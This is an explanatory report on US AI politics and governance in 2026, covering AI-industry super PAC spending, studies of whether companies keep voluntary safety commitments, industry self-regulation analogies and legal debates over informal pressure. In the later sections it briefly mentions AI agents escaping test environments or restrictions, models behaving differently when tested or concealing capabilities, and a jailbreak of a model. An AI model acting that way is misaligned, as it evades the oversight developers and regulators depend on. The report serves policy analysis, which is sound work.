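A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Most of the spending in the filings is independent expenditures, which pay for advertising that supports or opposes a candidate and is not coordinated with a campaign.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A single federal framework in place of stricter state rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
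| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million |
| Money raised | $80.8 million by its super PACs | $80 million by its nonprofit, as of September |
| Independent expenditures in filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million by its two party-focused super PACs |
| Total midterm spending, as reported | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
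| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled at the time | 10 of 17 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* adds up that network's filings. The Public First figure combines $18.5 million for Democrats' races, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, with $7.9 million for Republicans' races, from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Overhead, transfers to other committees and advertising by the nonprofits probably explain some of the gap between the filings and the larger totals.

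The networks' public claims may not match their filings. Leading the Future said it had raised more than $125 million in 2025, but its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for that year shows its main committee received $50.3 million. Pledges and gifts to its nonprofit may account for the rest.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The networks opposed each other most directly in Bores's Manhattan primary, where Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost. The most Leading the Future spent on a supporter was $5.2 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

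Crypto and AI super PACs spent $74.7 million backing the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races decided, according to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). These losses are limited evidence about AI money, because the crypto industry alone spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Both AI networks concentrated on primaries, where a few million dollars can make an unknown candidate familiar.

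Groups that spend money to elect a candidate cannot be sure the candidate will support their policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

Public opinion gives politicians a reason to keep their distance from the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The poll covers only people who voted and doesn't show which rules they want.

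The AI industry's political spending may help stop a strict federal law, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. It is less useful for overriding state laws, because that would take an act of Congress.

### Motives on the record and motives inferred

Leading the Future says openly that it wants a national framework instead of state rules, but its advertisements are less direct. The Nation found that ads from AI-linked groups usually avoid the subject of AI. The groups instead tell Democrats that a candidate will stand up to Trump, and Republicans that a candidate has Trump's endorsement. This shows that the strategists expected other subjects to win more votes, but not what a candidate promised in return for the help.

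The $25 million came from the Brockmans personally, and OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it. The record therefore doesn't fully support the common description of the network as OpenAI's super PAC. Greg Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

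Critics suggest that Anthropic promotes rules that would help its own business, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The company would gain if rivals had to match its safety spending, and it says openly that it wants rules for the whole industry. But those rules would bind Anthropic too, and it supports giving the government power to block its own models, which a company looking only for an advantage would have little reason to do.

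Dario Amodei gave $1 million to one of Public First's committees, and several other Anthropic employees gave six-figure sums. Because they probably own shares in the company, their donations could reflect either financial interest or a belief that stricter rules are needed. According to Transformer, a Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000 to the same committee and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000. Those two have no obvious financial reason to help Anthropic, so at least some of the money for stricter rules probably comes from people who think the rules are needed.

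## Evidence on whether voluntary commitments are kept and reduce harm

A company that weighs how hard a promise is to keep against the chance of getting caught breaking it is likely to keep the promises that are easy to keep or easy to check and neglect the others. Researchers have scored AI companies on their public promises, which provides a rough test of this prediction. Economists have also studied older pledges by chemical companies, nuclear operators and carmakers for decades.

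Keeping a promise does not always make anything safer. Suppose a developer promises to pay outsiders to attack its models before release. If it was already doing so, it can keep the promise without changing anything. If it starts paying outsiders but ignores their findings, its conduct has changed but its models are no safer. Researchers need different evidence for each question:

| Question | Evidence needed |
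|---|---|
| Did the company keep its promise? | A promise specific enough to check, and a record of what the company did |
| Did its conduct change because of the promise? | Its earlier conduct, and the conduct of similar companies that promised nothing |
| Did harm fall? | A count of the harm, and a way to rule out other causes |

Studies of AI companies mostly examine whether the companies kept their promises, judging only from public documents. Research on other industries offers more evidence about conduct and harm.

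### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

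The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, and either figure is the lowest for any commitment. The two figures differ because Palantir's score is zero in the text and 100% in a chart.

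Companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated media, averaging 92%. But half of the 16 companies made no models that produce audio or images, and most of those companies got the points automatically. The companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

Some of the results fit the idea that companies keep promises that require little of them. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which a company would do anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public safety information with the government.

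This study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before 2023 and no comparison with companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a closer fit with the early signatories' existing business practices. If so, the scores partly measure which companies were willing to sign first.

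### What the Seoul signatories published

The 2024 Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing a safety framework. Four companies have since joined the original sixteen, making twenty. Twelve have published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, failed to honor the commitment.

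Companies that published something did not always keep the promise in full. The Midas Project checked the first sixteen signatories at the deadline and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

The Seoul commitments provide the best evidence so far that a pledge changed what AI companies did. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline. The timing suggests that a fixed date and a public event helped, though the companies may also have been responding to upcoming European rules that would require similar documents.

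Companies promise fairly little in the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

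The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. The researchers scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company with a strong safety team but a thin document would score badly. The results matter for compliance because many of the promises are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them.

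### Promises that weaken between versions

A compliance score can also improve when a company promises less. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so failing to pause would no longer count as a broken commitment.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies make this kind of change and whether they point it out. He collected every public version he could find of the twelve frameworks and followed 710 individual commitments across twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the threshold for acting, who must act or how strongly the company was bound. He then checked whether the company disclosed the change in its own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

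About 75% of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, 64% of material changes were "silent", meaning that the company did not say in its account which commitment had changed and in which direction. By a looser standard, which also accepts a mention of the general subject, 30% were silent. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, with 70% and 52% of those changes silent by the strict standard.

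The companies differ in how much they disclose about their revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its main policy since version 2.2. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company changed a file's text but kept the same web address or version label.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, including for Anthropic's own policies. The author then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest, but no one else coded them independently. Repeated runs of the model mostly agreed, which shows consistency but not accuracy. He has released the texts and the coding, so others can redo the work.

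His finding also shows a gap in SB 53, which requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks but not to list each commitment that changed. A company can therefore explain the general purpose of a revision without identifying the commitments it weakened.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The grades use the American college scale, where an A is 4.0.

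| Company | Score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C in the table of results, C+ in the text |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |

The other four companies are Chinese or French, and none of them scored above a D-. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments but had still not published a framework.

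The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The reviewers also found almost no independent checks of companies' safety tests. Several outside testers were paid by the developers whose models they tested, and no company had run trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

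The index is a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises, because their grades also depend on things they never promised, such as endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the graders founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. Each grader also chose how to weight the indicators, so two graders could give different grades on the same evidence. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method does not suit companies that release open models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*.

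### Late and missing safety reports

In 2023 the companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model. Several releases in 2025 tested how they understood "significant":

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.
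- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. The company told TechCrunch that it did not need one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.
- xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. It also released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published one in August.

Google and OpenAI could argue that they had not broken their commitments, because nobody had precisely defined "experimental release" or "frontier model". xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, but it missed a three-month deadline it had set for itself. A late report still has some value, but customers can use the model for weeks before outside experts can look for gaps in the testing.

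SB 53 now requires such reports at release, so a three-week delay could break California law. A full count of late reports would help show whether the law has made a difference. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a similar count for China by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis checked 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found only nine with safety results published by launch. It gave no comparable figure for American companies.

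### What public documents miss

A company that does good safety work but does not disclose it will score badly in these studies. This probably matters most for the protection of model weights, because a detailed public description would help thieves. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish what the company had done. A zero from Wang and colleagues therefore means that they found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so.

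Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Wang's team gave companies credit for a helpful step even when another part of the business worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

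The index, published on July 7, 2026, rated OpenAI highest for assessing risks. The Hugging Face attack began four days later and exposed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that the graders could not have found in public documents.

The attack doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong. OpenAI runs more capable agents than most of the companies ranked below it, and a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. For the same reasons, researchers cannot test the scores just by counting each company's incidents.

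### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries offer better evidence on harm because some have counted pollution, accidents or crashes for decades. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accident prevention and community relations. The industry's main trade association required its members to take part.

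*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the program's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the emissions that plants reported to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, adjusted for plant size and the toxicity of each chemical. Members did not improve faster than nonmembers, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. At the time, companies mostly assessed their own compliance, and the industry association that ran the program had not expelled anyone for breaking its codes.

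In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Over the same period, pollution from all the plants in the study fell by about 4% a year.

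The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 69%, or three accidents per 100 plants each year.

One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while its neighbors bear most of the harm from everyday pollution. If so, companies may follow a voluntary code where it also protects them. AI developers similarly have strong reasons to prevent the theft of their model weights, but weaker reasons to prevent harm that falls mainly on strangers, such as an intrusion into someone else's computers.

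### The EPA's 33/50 program

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year early, and the agency presented the program as a success.

But the agency measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the program began, so its total included reductions companies had already made. It also included reductions by companies that never joined. The total could therefore have reached the target even if the program had no effect.

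Economists disagree about how much the program achieved. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, estimated that joining reduced chemical companies' releases by about 28% between 1991 and 1993. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, studied a broader set of companies and concluded that the reductions continued an earlier trend. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) noted that the law was already phasing out two of the program's 17 chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. When she excluded them, she found no reduction in several major industries.

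The later studies are more convincing because they account for the two most obvious alternative explanations, the earlier trend and the phase-outs. They also suggest caution in crediting pledges for the progress AI companies claim. A developer may report that its new model refuses more dangerous requests than the last one, but it might have made that improvement for its customers without any pledge.

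### The nuclear operators' institute

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

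INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other operators to inspect each plant about every two years. It rates the plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of colleagues. A poor rating can also raise the plant's insurance costs. INPO does not publish its inspection reports, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can see them.

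The regulator's power makes the peer pressure much stronger. In 1987 the regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect. After the closure, INPO's president took his complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

Automatic emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s, a large improvement in a useful warning sign. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, probably helped, but nobody can say by how much. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no nonmembers to compare. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and operators gained experience.

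### The carmakers' pledge on automatic braking

In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new cars by September 2022. The deadline for heavier pickup trucks and vans was 2025. Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect a likely collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration negotiated the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund.

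The carmakers reported their progress every year, and the two organizations published the figures. By the end of 2023, all twenty had fitted automatic braking to at least 95% of the lighter vehicles they were making. Jessica Cicchino (2017) of the insurance institute found that cars with automatic braking and a collision warning hit the vehicle in front about half as often as the same models without them. Together, these findings are strong evidence that harm fell.

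Showing that the pledge caused the change is harder. Carmakers were already introducing the system, and the insurance institute gave its best safety ratings only to cars that had it. All the large carmakers signed, so again there is no comparison group. The regulator claimed that the pledge would put the system in cars three years sooner than a rule could, but that was a forecast.

The pledge also set a low standard. A car could qualify by slowing down by 10 miles per hour in one low-speed test, and the system did not have to detect pedestrians. Consumer groups had petitioned for a binding rule in January 2016, but the regulator turned them down the following year. Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and the regulator issued it in 2024. By September 2029, cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and brake for pedestrians, even in the dark. The pledge may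 have brought basic automatic braking sooner but delayed better systems.

### The conditions for success

| | Responsible Care, to 2001 | 33/50 | Nuclear institute | Braking pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | No common target for emissions | Cuts of 33% and 50% by fixed dates | Plant ratings and counts of shutdowns | Brakes on nearly all new cars by 2022 |
| Outside inspection | Little; companies assessed themselves | None; companies reported their own emissions | Regular visits by INPO and other operators | Public yearly figures and crash-test ratings |
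| Sanctions among members | None used | None | Embarrassment before peers, higher insurance costs | None |
| Threat of regulation | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes | Very strong; the regulator can close a plant | Yes; a petition for a rule |
| Result | More pollution, fewer accidents | Target met, effect doubtful | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, cause uncertain | Pledge kept, fewer crashes |

Companies in all four cases faced a threat of regulation, including the case in which pollution rose, so the threat is probably not enough by itself. A measurable target is not enough either, because the companies in the 33/50 program could meet theirs through cuts they would have made anyway. In the two more successful programs, people outside the company could check whether it had kept its commitment. Anyone can check whether a car has automatic brakes, and INPO sends inspectors into nuclear plants.

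Sanctions among members seem to matter more when the work is hard to observe. The carmakers did not need them because regulators, insurers and buyers could all see which companies were behind. Nuclear safety depends on daily habits inside a plant, so the operators needed a way to put pressure on one another.

Four cases are too few to establish how much each condition contributes. The fall in accidents under Responsible Care also doesn't fit this account well, since it happened with little outside inspection. Companies can evidently keep some promises without being watched, particularly when they would bear much of the losses from failure.

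### How the AI arrangements compare

The Accord's signatories have a deadline for hiring auditors, which is easy to check, but no deadline for making their safety controls work. Developers could report better measures, such as the share of their training runs that they monitor or how long they take to notice that an agent has left its test environment. A promise to find cases like Anthropic's false murder tip within a week would also be easy to judge.

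**Outside inspection.** *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which AI companies define safety, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are a significant change from this, and METR's access at Anthropic is the industry's closest equivalent to an INPO inspection. But INPO inspects every operator and rates them on the same scale, whereas each AI evaluator has negotiated its own access, so their findings will be hard to compare. CAISI tests models from several companies but no longer publishes the results.

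The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes the leading developers, has no publicly known record of penalizing a member. Its members scored an average of 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other companies, but the companies that joined may already have cared more about safety. In February 2026, the forum announced that members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities under an agreement signed the year before, but it did not say which members.

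In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a stronger industry body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority can fine or expel stockbrokers, and most brokers must belong to it to do business with the public. But an AI company could leave a voluntary body and keep selling its models, and rivals that acted together to punish it might face an antitrust suit.

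**A credible threat of regulation** is the condition that American AI policy comes closest to meeting. Officials took Fable 5 offline in June, several states have passed laws, and a more demanding Congress arrives in January. But the threat makes companies keep their promises only if breaking one makes regulation more likely. When the Commerce Department and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, neither accused it of breaking a safety pledge. A developer would learn from these cases to stay on good terms with officials, which may have little to do with keeping its safety promises.

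### Where the analogies fail

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which should make it easier for them to watch one another and for officials to watch them all. It also makes it almost impossible to repeat the research on Responsible Care, which compared thousands of plants inside and outside the program. If five frontier developers sign a pledge and become more careful, researchers have no similar group of non-signers to compare them with.

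AI developers also compete more fiercely than nuclear operators did. When INPO began, most operators were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share their mistakes without losing business. An AI developer may lose customers to a competitor within days if it admits to a weakness, and may lose even more if it delays a model to fix a problem.

AI also changes faster than the products in the older cases. The carmakers could name a device in 2016 and still want it six years later. An AI company that promised in 2023 to run particular tests would now be running tests that its newest models pass easily. If it changes the tests, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is making a necessary update or weakening its commitment. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Stelling and colleagues say AI is harder to manage than older dangerous industries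 partly because a system might conceal what it can do.

The largest difference is in the harm the promises are meant to prevent. Regulators can count car crashes every year, but the worst outcomes AI companies describe have never happened and might happen only once. Suppose a pledge halves the annual chance of an AI catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would rise only from about 90% to 95%, so researchers could learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the pledge worked.

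The nuclear industry dealt with this problem by counting smaller events, such as emergency shutdowns, that occur much more often than meltdowns. AI companies could count the times an agent gets past its restrictions. These escapes are harder to count than emergency shutdowns because a developer may not notice one for months. If reported escapes doubled next year, the agents might have become more dangerous, or the companies might have started looking properly. To tell which, researchers would need to know what share of its agents' activity each company monitored in both years, and no company has to publish that figure.

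## Negotiation or fixed rules: the arguments tested

Nobody can yet measure whether negotiation or fixed rules would prevent more harm from frontier AI. The choice therefore depends heavily on arguments about what officials know, how companies respond to pressure and how much to trust either. Legal scholars developed most of these arguments before frontier models existed, in disputes over internet providers, toys and bank rescues.

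### Wu's case for threats

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, makes the most direct academic defense of informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). He uses "threat" to mean a speech, warning letter or private meeting in which an official makes clear what behavior they want and warns of possible action. He argues that officials can reasonably use threats instead of law when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, but that threats are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

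One of his examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to reach the applications they chose. No rule required this. The FCC later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. In less than a month, the company agreed to follow Powell's principles and paid $15,000, according to *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), a reply to Wu by Jerry Brito, then at the Mercatus Center.

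### Four claims for negotiation, and the objections

**Frontier AI changes faster than legislatures can act.** In Wu's account, officials facing a fast-changing industry can make law, do nothing or issue threats. If they make law, they base a lasting requirement on "poorly developed facts" and then wait for the courts to review it. If they do nothing, the public has no say while the industry establishes its practices.

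Brito calls this a false choice because agencies can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start writing a rule and drop it. Federal law also lets them issue emergency rules without the usual comment period. He is right about agencies in general. The Commerce Department can also skip that period when it issues export rules for frontier models, as it did for the weights of advanced models in January 2025. But no statute lets an agency write general safety rules for these models, so his reply is weaker for dangers unrelated to exports. The lack of such a statute is also a reason for Congress to pass one.

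**Companies know more than officials do.** Brito answers that an official who knows too little to write a good rule also knows too little to make a good threat. Wu thinks a mistaken threat does less harm than a mistaken rule because the official can usually retract it. Brito doubts that officials will back down, because they have reputations to protect.

The Fable 5 shutdown partly supports both arguments. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls after 18 days, far sooner than an agency could normally repeal a regulation. But customers lost access to the model in the meantime, and officials lifted the controls only after Anthropic made promises.

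**Cooperation brings out information that companies would otherwise hide.** Developers give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, though no law requires it. They would probably share less if every bad result led to a fine. But companies also need protection when they report problems, and a fixed rule is more dependable than an official's goodwill. After Amazon's researchers reported a flaw in Fable 5, officials forced the model offline, and the next company that finds a jailbreak may hesitate to report it. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential federal system partly because a published policy shields them from penalties for many honest errors.

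**Early rules may lock in the wrong requirement.** A threshold based on computing power, for example, could miss a small but dangerous model. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting an expiry date or letting an agency update the details. Informal demands can also last for years. The FCC turned Powell's speech into a policy statement in 2005 and enforced it against Comcast in 2008. In 2010, about six years after officials began pressing the principles on the industry, a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had no authority to enforce them against Comcast.

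### The limits of Wu's argument

Wu accepts that officials abuse threats and lists uses he considers presumptively abusive, such as getting around limits Congress set on an agency's power. Brito points out that Wu never says who would enforce the list. Wu also relies on "faith that agencies will be good proxies for the public's interest", and Brito thinks the economic evidence refutes that faith. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar objection to the 2026 order on early government access, asking for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

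Brito's example is the company behind Buckyballs, small magnetic balls sold as a desk toy. In 2010 the Consumer Product Safety Commission objected to the "13+" label because a new standard covered children under 14. The company changed its labels, added warnings and worked with the agency on a voluntary recall. Brito argues that the agency's threats later drove the company out of business anyway. The example shows that a company cannot always rely on an informal settlement. It is less persuasive as evidence of needless interference, because children had swallowed the magnets and suffered intestinal blockages.

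Wu's distinction between changing and settled industries can also apply within AI policy. Nobody knows what next year's models will be able to do, so officials may need to improvise when a new danger appears. But three states have already adopted similar duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. By Wu's argument, officials have little reason to keep bargaining over those duties.

### Davidoff and Zaring on government by deal

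*Regulation by Deal* (2009), by Steven Davidoff and David Zaring, studies how officials rescued financial companies in 2008. Its abstract describes a team, largely of investment bankers, that made one deal after another, stretching the limits of its legal authority without quite exceeding them, and that often cared more about closing the current deal than about being consistent. (The abstract is reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*.)

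In *The Dealmaking State*, the same two scholars (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2016; Davidoff had changed his surname) argue that speed often justifies the costs of these deals in a financial crisis. They cite one estimate that the government paid out $623 billion and got back about $698 billion, though they caution that this ignores the risk taxpayers bore. They think the usual procedures should apply outside an emergency. The rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows why, because officials arranged it in a hurry and eight years later the government still had not found a way out.

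Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, argue that politics, not legal limits, shaped the government's response to the 2008 financial crisis. If they are right, a statute might not restrain officials in an AI emergency either. It could still give officials a lawful procedure and give others a published standard to hold them to.

### Five advantages of fixed rules, and the replies

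**Equal treatment** is the simplest advantage of fixed rules. A rule applies to every company in its class, while a deal favors some companies over others with the government's endorsement. Large companies can capture either process. They can shape rules to burden smaller rivals, which is the usual objection to this argument, but they can also capture private talks, which leave less evidence.

An agency writing an ordinary regulation must publish a proposal, take comments and explain its final choice, which lets outsiders find mistakes. Critics reply that companies then learn to do only what the rules list. A developer could pass every required test and still release a dangerous model because the tests were out of date. Inspectors who can examine more than the paperwork would help, but they are needed just as much under negotiated promises.

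**Appeal** is hard when the government relies only on a deal. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring (2018) explain in *Transactional Administration* that outsiders often lack standing, the legal right to sue, and that Congress cannot easily supervise deals. Their earlier paper adds that fear of reprisals may keep companies from suing. The main counterargument is that courts are slow, as Anthropic learned in its case against the Pentagon. But even a slow case can force officials to put their reasons on the record.

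**Survival across administrations** matters to a company planning several years ahead. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day, but repealing a regulation takes months and changing a statute requires an act of Congress. The counterargument is that a rule that survives an election may also outlast its usefulness. Legislators can set in statute the parts that should change slowly, such as the right to a hearing, and let an agency choose the tests.

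**Resistance to favoritism** is the advantage of fixed rules most relevant to 2026. As president-elect in 2016, Trump announced a deal in which an air-conditioning company received local tax breaks for not moving jobs to Mexico. Personal relationships seem to have helped Anthropic. In late June 2026, Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped calm the company's dispute with the administration. The Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5's return, although other agencies had already judged it safe. A company without cabinet support might have waited longer.

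Rules reduce favoritism but cannot end it, because officials still choose whom to investigate. For deals that go ahead anyway, Davidoff Solomon and Zaring recommend transparency, a waiting period before the deal takes effect, and the same terms for similar companies. A waiting period makes little sense when a dangerous model is about to launch. But officials could have followed the other two recommendations in June by publishing their reasons for limiting GPT-5.6 and asking for the same limits on any comparable model.

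### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

The Constitution also limits informal pressure, at least where speech is involved. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it found objectionable for young readers. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited them afterwards. The Court ruled that this was a system of informal censorship.

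The Supreme Court applied the principle again in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which now also has duties under the state's frontier AI law. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously let the NRA's claim proceed. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to drop it, but may not use her office to coerce them in order to punish or suppress the group's speech.

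The NRA-endorsed insurance programs had broken New York law, so the case also shows how an official could enforce a valid fixed rule selectively. That possibility is the weakness in the argument that rules prevent favoritism.

The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four factors that help courts tell persuasion from coercion:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
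- whether the official has regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

By these factors, some of the pressure on AI companies looks coercive. Emil Michael of the Pentagon threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, which another part of the same administration could impose.

But coercion violates the First Amendment only if the official is trying to punish or suppress speech. An official who asks a developer to delay a model because it can break into computers is worried about what the model does, not about an opinion. No court appears to have applied *Bantam Books* or *Vullo* to such a request.

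A developer that publishes a model's weights might argue that publication is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The argument is harder to make for weights, because programmers read source code to learn from one another and hardly anyone can read weights that way. A company that only sells access to its model would find the argument even harder to make.

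The speech cases fit better if officials require a model to give different political answers as a condition of its release, or press a cloud provider to drop a developer because of the developer's lobbying. Officials can also violate the First Amendment by retaliating against the developer directly, as the San Francisco judge found in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

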